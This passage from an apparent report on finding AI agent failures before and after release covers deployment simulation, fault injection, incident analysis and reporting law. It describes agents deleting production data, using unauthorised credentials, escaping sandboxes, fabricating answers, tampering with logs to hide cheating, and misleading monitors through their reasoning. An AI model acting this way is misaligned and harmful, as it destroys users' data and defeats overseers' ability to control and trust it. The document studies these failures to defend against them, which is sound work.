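- 67 were duplicates
- 79 were new

Experts scored the 79, and only three exceeded the threshold for high risk. All three concerned responsibility. In one, for instance, nobody was assigned to check the outlines the software draws on a patient's scan. The highest-scoring one, a skipped quality check, closely resembled an entry in an earlier FMEA, but the researchers counted it as new because the cause was different. Clinical users in South Africa found the responsibility problems plausible but said their own procedures guarded against them.

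So the models found failures that two expert analyses had missed, but people had to read and discard 111 other entries. The models were a poor guide to priorities. They gave the 79 new failures an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The study did not compare either set of scores with real incidents, so nobody knows which was more accurate. Nair and colleagues also do not report how many of the experts' original failure modes the models missed, so their results do not show whether AI could replace the experts' work.

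A much larger, independent comparison points to similar weaknesses. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard cases from certified car safety engineers and held out 1,000 of them to test nine models. All the cases involved a car accelerating or applying drive force when it should not. The models were very good at naming who was at risk, but much worse at explaining how the fault would lead to danger in the given situation, where none scored above 0.20 out of 1. They often left out a critical detail of the scenario, and reviewers can easily miss the omission because the rest of the text reads well.

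The models also had to assign each case to a risk class under the car industry's safety standard. The best score was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally. Asking the models to write out their reasoning led them to make the most dangerous kind of mistake more often, classing a hazard that needs special safety measures as needing none. They did this for 41.0% of such hazards, up from 14.9%. Two engineers who reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time, but they were checking existing answers, which is easier than classifying the cases from scratch.

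An AI draft is therefore most useful for adding to a list that people have already written. People should decide what matters and check each entry against the real system. A team can also measure what the model misses by not showing it the human list. If people list 40 failure modes, the model lists 60 valid ones, and 20 appear on both lists, the formula that Potts and colleagues used estimates a total of about 118, of which the team has found 80. The true total is probably higher, because a model trained on human writing is likely to miss some of the same failure modes as the people checking it.

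## Simulating deployment and injecting faults before release

A team has to run an agent to find out how often it will fail and what it will do when something around it breaks, because a list of possible failures doesn't show either. In deployment simulation, the team replays contexts from real use with an unreleased model to predict how that model will behave after release. In fault injection, the team deliberately makes a tool fail or return bad data and watches how the agent responds. A team can also break one of its own rules on purpose to check that the safeguard behind the rule works.

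### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI published its method in June 2026. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. The candidate model, which is awaiting release, writes the next reply.
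3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) counts the cases. The researchers freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader counts cases in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

The audit can reveal failures that nobody had thought of, while the counts cover those that somebody had thought of but nobody had tested for. The counts also estimate how often users will meet these failures, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do.

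Replay also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with about 99–100% of conventional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tools. The data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the main results concern chat.

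The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The baseline, OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, was right in 7. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7. The simulation is probably better, but the comparison covers only 13 cases from three changes of model.

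The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much further out. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something.

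| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that each behaviour stays as common as it was in the previous model. The results did not support it (p = 0.66, where support conventionally requires a value below 0.05). A forecast scored worse the lower the probability it had given to the actual number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A loss on fabricated facts cancelled the similarly large gain on lying about tools, and the miss on calculator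 hacking made the total worse.

The simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the simple assumption in eight of them. But OpenAI could identify those categories only after release, and a team deciding whether to launch doesn't know which rates will change.

Some of the forecasts were also made after release. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, though nobody on the team had yet looked at the results. The March forecasts didn't beat the assumption of unchanged rates either.

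The forecast for calculator hacking was 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. OpenAI suspects that it generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, and has since corrected this. The paper estimates that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

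### Why the calculator-hacking discovery is retrospective

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find a failure nobody has thought of. The behaviour reached users with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later simulated that release and concluded that the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. But the researchers already knew the behaviour existed, whereas a team reading an audit report before a launch has to decide which findings are real without that knowledge.

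That behaviour was also easy to detect, because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's results. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A stronger test would be whether an audit before release flags a new behaviour that later appears in real use. This couldn't be tested on GPT-5.4, because the search of its real conversations found no new misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI audited a simulation of it and again found no new kind of misbehaviour.

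### Simulated tools for agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change systems outside the conversation, such as files, websites and databases. These systems have usually changed by the time of the replay, and restoring their earlier state exactly is often impractical. If the team lets the unreleased agent use the live systems instead, the agent may cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict.

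In a separate experiment, OpenAI had another language model stand in for the tools and write the result that each call would have returned. The researchers replayed about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, this time with GPT-5.5. The model simulating the tools had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
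- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

That result shows that the simulated sessions looked right, but not that they got the consequences of the agent's actions right. If someone had replayed the PocketOS session this way, the model simulating Railway's interface might have relied on the same false assumption as PocketOS, that a token for web domains could not delete a storage volume, and returned a plausible refusal. Read-only access could not have corrected this, because it can't be used to test a deletion. The transcript would still have shown the agent trying to delete a volume with a token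 nobody gave it, which should have been enough of a warning.

OpenAI has since used the method on agents it was about to release. From its simulation, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5. A reasonable user would not expect such actions and would strongly object to them, as with deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from employees using a near-final version of the same model, so the forecast did not rest only on older traffic. OpenAI had also replayed conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, but it later changed its simulation too much to check those forecasts fairly.

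One case from the monitoring resembles the PocketOS case. A job could not read its cloud files, so the agent searched hidden stores of credentials and copied access tokens to another machine. OpenAI described this in the model's system card, called the overall rates low, and advised users to supervise the agent's work. A simulation can't determine whether that response is adequate. If a team already knows of a failure and has left it in place, a forecast can at most give the person with authority to stop the launch a number to use in their argument.

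Forecasts also depend on graders being able to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders had judged GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. If they did the same for Astra, some of the drop could be misbehaviour they missed.

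### When there is no traffic to replay

Replay requires conversations from an earlier deployment. A company launching its first product has none, and a new tool has no record of past calls. A company with millions of conversations has the same problem when it gives its agent a new permission, because nobody has yet asked the agent to use it. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol came from ordinary coding work inside the company, so it did not cover the hacking tests in which the same model helped attack Hugging Face in July.

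Public data can partly substitute for private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In the main paper, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real rate.

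Simulating deployment worked much less well for agents. In the six categories closest to agents' work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent working for hours.

The online shop planning a refund agent could replay old emails that customers sent to its human staff. The emails would show realistic requests, but not how customers will behave once they know they are dealing with an agent. The shop would have to create its own test conditions for the payment company's responses.

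### Injecting faults into an agent's tools

Teams can inject faults without any earlier traffic. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for a team to wait for them in a live system. Engineers used the technique long before language models. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down servers to check that the wider system starts new ones. Netflix did this in production, an approach known as chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapted to evaluate agents. A team whose agent can move money or delete data should first inject faults into a copy of the system.

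The shop could inject four common kinds of fault like this:

| Fault | Test in a copy of the system | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | The order database does not respond | Try again, then report that the order can't be checked |
| Stale data | The order record predates an earlier refund | Notice the date and fetch the current record |
| Wrong permissions | The database refuses access, and a stronger key lies within reach | Report the problem and leave the key alone |
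| Misleading response | The payment tool reports a refund that it did not make | Look up the payment before telling the customer |

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for such tests. The tool records a normal run, including every response from the agent's tools, then repeats the run with one response changed. The other calls get their recorded responses unless the agent takes a different path. Since only one response is changed, the developer can be fairly confident that it caused any change in behaviour. The developer can then add a fix and run the agent against the same fault.

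Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios, and each set-up passed between 77 and 105. The agents handled visible errors well, passing an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten scenarios for each type of tool failure. For stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the averages were between 4.2 and 5.2. In one scenario, the user asked for the current population of India and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

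Mazumder and Lia found that automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten. None of the fixes they tried helped much with stale data, where the score stayed at three or four. A retry would only fetch the same old figure. They wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat this weakness as a hypothesis, but a larger experiment found much the same pattern.

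### Incomplete data and confident answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, injecting nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, agents reached the correct answer in 19–68% of runs and confidently stated a wrong one in 6–26%. The type of fault explained more of the variation in wrong answers than the model did.

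| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table without reporting an error. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because in over a quarter of the runs where this fault fired, the response contained nothing to cut.

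Kaynar and colleagues also kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents made up answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit refusal. In the partial-data failures, as with the invented Hugging Face crisis in Wu's assistant, the model wrote a fluent answer from bad input that nothing had flagged.

The obvious remedies worked worst on this fault. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with incomplete data they rose from 38% to 40%. Adding a second model to supervise the agent, along with code that compared the agent's answers with the tool results, reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with incomplete data. The supervisor began its step-by-step review only after an error appeared, and a truncated table produces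 no error. Changing the tool to also return the total number of rows would probably work better, because ordinary code could then compare that total with the number of rows received.

Two of the four models were versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the strongest current agents would perform. The ordering of the faults is more useful to a team with limited time, because it suggests injecting plausible but incomplete data before testing another timeout.

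### What counts as passing

Before injecting a fault, a team has to decide how the agent should respond. In one part of their experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file they had been denied access to. The share of runs in which DeepSeek-V4 reached the correct answer rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, and they counted this as successful recovery. In Mazumder and Lia's tool, an agent passes a permission test only if it reports the refusal and doesn't work around it. A company that locked the file on purpose would agree with this rule, because unlocking the file is an unauthorised action. A high score for recovering from denied access may therefore reflect the same behaviour that led to the deletion of PocketOS's database.

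A failed test can also have more than one explanation. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used simulated shops and airlines in which a tool sometimes reported changing a flight booking when it had not. An agent that then tells the customer the flight has changed may have ignored contrary evidence, or may never have looked for it. Across 1,191 runs with this and three other faults, the researchers found 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. In only 17 of these did the evidence appear before the agent first used the information.

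The two explanations need different fixes. If the agent doesn't check the booking, ordinary code can reread it after every change and show the agent the result. That won't help if the agent sees the contradiction and continues anyway.

Fault injection mainly addresses failures that somebody has thought of but not tested, because a person has to choose the fault. FMEA and STPA are good sources of faults to inject. The agent can still react in a way nobody expected, such as by unlocking a file, so a test can reveal a failure mode that nobody had listed. Changing only one response at a time, as AgentCheck does, could miss failures like the invented crisis, which came from several faults in a row. None of these studies followed agents into live use, so they do not show whether teams that inject faults have fewer incidents.

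### Breaking a safeguard to see whether it works

A check that reports no problems looks the same whether the system is healthy or the check is broken. In Wu's assistant, 67 checks had been running empty code for months.

Wu found them through sabotage validation. For every new check, Wu introduces the fault it should catch, confirms that the check reports it, and then removes the fault. The practice also exposed checks that searched the system's code for a phrase and found it only in their own text.

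Alarms also need to be tested with injected faults. During the nine-hour outage of the assistant's gateway, a quiet-hours filter blocked both message channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A monitoring program recorded a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was running. If Wu had switched off the gateway on purpose during quiet hours, the test could have revealed all three faults in one evening.

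After Wu's repairs, the safeguards caught all 16 destructive scenarios that Wu had staged. This result provides little evidence about whether they would catch failures that Wu did not think to stage.

For the refund agent, the shop could request a $101 refund in a copy of the system and confirm that the refund waits for a supervisor. It could then try a 41st refund in one day. It should send these requests from a simple script as well as through the agent, because if the model declines to make a forbidden request, the request never reaches the safeguard and the safeguard goes untested. PocketOS could have created an empty storage volume and tried to delete it with the token for web domains.

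These tests address a particular form of the second cause of late discovery, in which somebody anticipated the failure and built a defence but nobody tested it. They are also quick to repeat. A script that asks for a $101 refund takes seconds to run, so the shop can run it whenever it changes the model, the tools or the permissions, and hold back the change if the refund goes through.

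## Turning incidents and near misses into design checks

An incident shows a team at least one fault that its earlier checks missed. If the team can work out how the failure happened, it can build a check that catches the same failure, and perhaps related ones, next time. This works best for known failures that nobody has tested for. Other teams' incidents can also reveal failures the team has never imagined.

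### What a postmortem should record

A postmortem that ends with "the model made a mistake" gives a team nothing to change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation to divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as the agent's training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools, stay the same wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent received, are specific to the situation. Cognitive errors (the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person) are flaws in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, choosing badly or carrying out a choice wrongly.

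Applied to PocketOS, the framework might give this:

| Group | Possible causes at PocketOS | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The model tended to take credentials, and its rule about destructive commands mentioned only git | The exact model version, Cursor's instructions and its settings |
| Contextual factors | The staging login failed, and a token with access to everything lay within reach | The task, the token's permissions, and the state of the volume and backups before and after |
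| Cognitive errors | The agent apparently assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging | A full record of its reasoning and tool calls |

Sorting causes this way helps because different organisations control them. Anthropic could change the model, Cursor could change its instructions, Railway could change the token's permissions, and PocketOS could store the token elsewhere.

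Investigators need records that were saved before the investigation began. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping every component's inputs and outputs, a log of changes to the system, and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. Sensitive parts can be left out of a published report. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Some of the silent failures in Wu's assistant lasted longer than that, so a team with the same policy could lose the record of how such a failure began. They suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases.

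The paper illustrates the need for logs with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public accounts do not establish whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures need different fixes. The paper's framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that teams using it fix more faults.

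It also helps to ask, as Wu does, why the failure happened when it did and not earlier. A postmortem should also record what investigators were unable to inspect. During the long backup failure, the operating system blocked several diagnostic tools, which then returned nothing. Investigators recorded those empty results as normal, which helped hide the cause for weeks.

### Why repairing the trigger is not enough

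Wu divides the cause of each failure into a trigger that starts it, a design flaw that spreads it, and a gap that hides it. In the false Hugging Face crisis, the trigger was a malformed character. The design flaw was that error messages went into the same channel as results, and the gap was that no check detected errors where the signals should have been.

If Wu had only removed malformed characters from incoming text, the next timeout would have put a different error message into the store of signals, and the model could have produced another false crisis from it. Sending errors to a separate channel prevents this regardless of what caused the error.

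Wu argues that a team can never list all the triggers, because the outside world keeps producing new ones, but that the flaws and gaps are in the team's own design. According to Wu, whenever a failure came back, the earlier repair had dealt only with the trigger.

Wu requires a diagram of the whole chain of causes before anyone changes the code, partly because the AI that helps maintain the system is quick to suggest plausible repairs. Its suggestions once led to five successive repairs of a problem that copying one file would have fixed.

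### From one repair to an automatic check

A lesson can go through three steps, which Wu illustrates with a missing import, the line that loads a piece of software before a program uses it:

1. **Repair the fault.** Wu added the missing import in one place. Two days later, an automated tool inserted new code into eight scripts without the import it needed. The new code failed in all eight, but a guard let the jobs continue without it, and every test passed.
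2. **Write a general rule.** Here the rule is that inserted code must import everything it uses. A rule covers more than one script, but only if people remember it.
3. **Enforce the rule automatically.** A scanner searches all the code for violations whenever somebody changes it and again in a daily audit.

By the end of the study, Wu had 23 general rules and 14 scanners. No failure covered by a rule with a scanner had recurred, and every failure that did recur involved a lesson that had not gone past the first step.

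This is weaker evidence for scanners than it seems. If every recurrence came from the first step, lessons that had reached only the second step did not recur either, so we cannot tell from the record whether automation added anything to the written rules. The study lasted only eight weeks, many scanners existed for just part of that time, and unnoticed recurrences would not have been counted. Scanners probably help as a system grows and more people change it, but Wu's study did not test that.

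The refund agent might issue a second refund because the payment company's confirmation of the first got lost. The shop could fix that one retry, but a general rule would require a unique number on every request that moves money. An automatic check would then reject any new payment tool that sends a request without one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

In August 2026, Anthropic set rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Most of the rules correspond to a particular fault in Anthropic's own incidents.

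| Fault | New rule |
|---|---|
| A misunderstanding left the internet connection open | Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision |
| Some targets were out of reach, so the model could not finish its task | Confirm that each task is solvable |
| Prompts did not say which systems were in scope | State the permitted targets, actions and network limits |
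| Prompts wrongly said there was no internet access | Give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" |
| Nobody intervened during the runs | Monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope |

The rule about solvable tasks applies more widely than a fix to Irregular's network, because it removes a common reason for agents to look for another way out. It would also have applied to the tasks behind OpenAI's incident. Anthropic asks its partners to commit to these rules and follows them itself, but it has not published any measure of whether they reduce incidents.

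Anthropic also turned the incidents into tests that it now runs before every release. One is the hacking exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

These rates probably overstate what the models would do in a fixed test, because another model adapts each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated something about the situation as fake. The lower rate doesn't show that the new tests made the models safer, because Anthropic was not tracking the biased reasoning behind the incidents when it trained the newer models.

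In the original incident, Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. A team that uses one model to watch another could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

OpenAI mainly changed how it responds to warnings. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also working on software to stop an evaluation when nobody responds.

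This rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued even though responders had found agents misusing the package server. But it depends on what responders accept as a false alarm. If they expect a hacking test to scan networks, they could dismiss a scan within the half hour. OpenAI is therefore defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised communication between agents, and who may pause a run or approve its restart.

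### Learning from other people's incidents

A team can learn from other teams' failures before it has its own. The Agent Incident Registry labels each record with details such as the type of system, what started the event and whether an attacker was involved. Someone designing a coding agent in early 2026 could have searched public reports for failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues include one from July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion. An agent at the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

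Teams can also use the registry to find what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks. The tests correspond to three of the registry's 12 types of system, and every test involves an attacker planting instructions. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests without being checked for a failure like the one at PocketOS.

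However, a team cannot use the registry's counts to work out which failures to expect most often. The registry also lacks some details a designer would want. For example, none of the 487 records establishes the agent's level of tool access. Kumar and colleagues do not test whether teams that use the registry have fewer incidents.

Companies can publish more detail themselves. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour and a process for publishing future ones. Any employee can propose a case, and each report will cover what happened, any harm and how the company discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI may publish before it has finished investigating or fixing the problem.

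Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an agent given an ordinary task, answering a question about earnings in a California county. The agent found an exposed API key, used it without permission, and made up the figures when it still could not get them. A designer could turn this into a test by asking an agent for unavailable data and leaving an API key where it can be found.

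OpenAI still decides which cases to publish. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that the company knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The six reports also don't cover every case or show how often such cases occur.

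### What the law requires developers to report

Reports required by law will probably help designers less. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models and defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which the law firm O’Melveny summarises as:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
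- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The PocketOS deletion fits none of the four kinds. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody either, but OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their logs to hide cheating from the evaluator, which is closer to the last kind.

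Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

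From the same date, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the EU, reports under the code of practice go to the authorities, not the public. The wiki episode does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

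Regulators can learn of a serious danger through these laws, but a designer needs to know how the failure happened. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, yet a broad classification could put both under "vehicle collision". An annual summary that grouped incidents this way would not help anyone choose a test.

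### When to act on a near miss

Nobody has measured which thresholds for near misses work best, so a team has to set them by judgment. Severity is a better guide than frequency, because a team should not wait for a second example of an action that nobody can undo. The shop with the refund agent might start with these:

| What happened, without causing harm | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to use access that nobody gave it | Stop the agent, and restart it only after a repair and a test |
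| A safeguard did not work when needed | Write a full postmortem, as for an incident |
| A person stopped an irreversible action just in time | Write a postmortem within a week and add an automatic check |
| A check blocked a mistake that staff could easily have reversed | Log it, and investigate after the third in a month |

OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have met the first threshold.

Acting on every warning can take a lot of staff time. Suppose a coding agent makes 100,000 runs, and one in 10,000 contains a serious violation. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will raise nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend about 168 hours checking.

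Pausing for an alarm that is probably false can still be right. If a pause costs $200 and prevents an average loss of $50,000 when the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.4% (200 ÷ 50,000). In this example, that chance is about 0.9%. But people who see more than 100 false alarms for each real one may stop looking closely, so a more precise monitor is often the better investment. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs, there would be about 11 false alarms for each real one.

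Some monitors are too sensitive to use in certain work. Anthropic found that its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, but they also react to the instructions for any hacking exercise, so it leaves them off during cybersecurity evaluations. By contrast, reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, so Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing such warnings.

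A warning can also be too weak to justify a decision either way. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught it to respect limits. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. When a difference in safety results could be due to chance, a team can run more tests before choosing the more convenient version.

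### Does this only prevent the last incident?

Wu's record gives some support to this objection. Silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as Wu added checks, each time in a new form. One repair, a helper meant to retry failed operations, caused a worse failure by stopping about 20 scripts partway through.

A check based on one incident can miss harmful behavior that appears in a different scenario. Anthropic built a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack. But one of them, Mythos 5, acted harmfully in 82% of runs in Anthropic's other hacking scenario.

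A general rule covers a new failure if that failure can only happen through an action the rule controls. For example, Wu's rule that the agent's file tools cannot write to special files protects even the special files that have never caused trouble, whatever the agent's reason for writing to them. It would not stop an agent from changing such a file from a command line, which does not use the file tools.

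The Replit and PocketOS agents both had instructions against some kinds of destructive change, and both deleted live data. These cases suggest another general rule, that teams must back every such ban with a restriction outside the model. That rule would apply to both cases, whereas removing one token from one computer would help only PocketOS.

A team can estimate how general a proposed rule is by testing it on incidents that weren't used to write it, including other companies' cases from the registry. If the rule would have stopped only the original incident, it is a repair for that incident rather than a general check. Even a rule that does well on past cases may not cover a mechanism that hasn't been recorded before, such as the unknown weaknesses that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory.

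## Limiting damage from failures nobody predicted

A team cannot write a check for a failure that nobody has imagined and that has never happened. It can still limit the damage, for example by giving the agent less access or by keeping copies of data where the agent can't delete them. Some people argue that teams should put more effort into limiting damage and less into prediction.

### Anticipation and resilience

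In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with risk. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", as quoted from the book in the essay *Carrying the Fire*. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, though he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

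His main reason was that prevention requires people to know more than resilience does. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that preventing a harm requires knowing what it will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources, such as knowledge, money and the ability to organise, which help with many kinds of trouble. Money spent preventing the wrong danger is not available when a different one arises.

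PocketOS's database was restored from off-site copies. Abdelwahab explains that Railway kept them in case of hardware failure, natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. That list did not include AI agents, but because Railway had prepared for data loss, it did not need to predict this cause.

One rescue is not much evidence, and there is little from elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds almost no concrete research on whether resilience measures work for AI, but this finding is about measures for whole societies, such as education, and has little bearing on backups.

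### The laboratories' case for iterative deployment

AI laboratories make a similar argument for iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and using what they learn from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company does not assume it can predict every problem from theory. The argument depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly. If a new model is much more capable than the last, experience with the old one may be a poor guide.

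OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's evaluations had missed. Only a few employees were using it at the time. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for its benchmark asked for a pull request on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

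OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that checks the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no figures for the replays, which covered known misbehavior.

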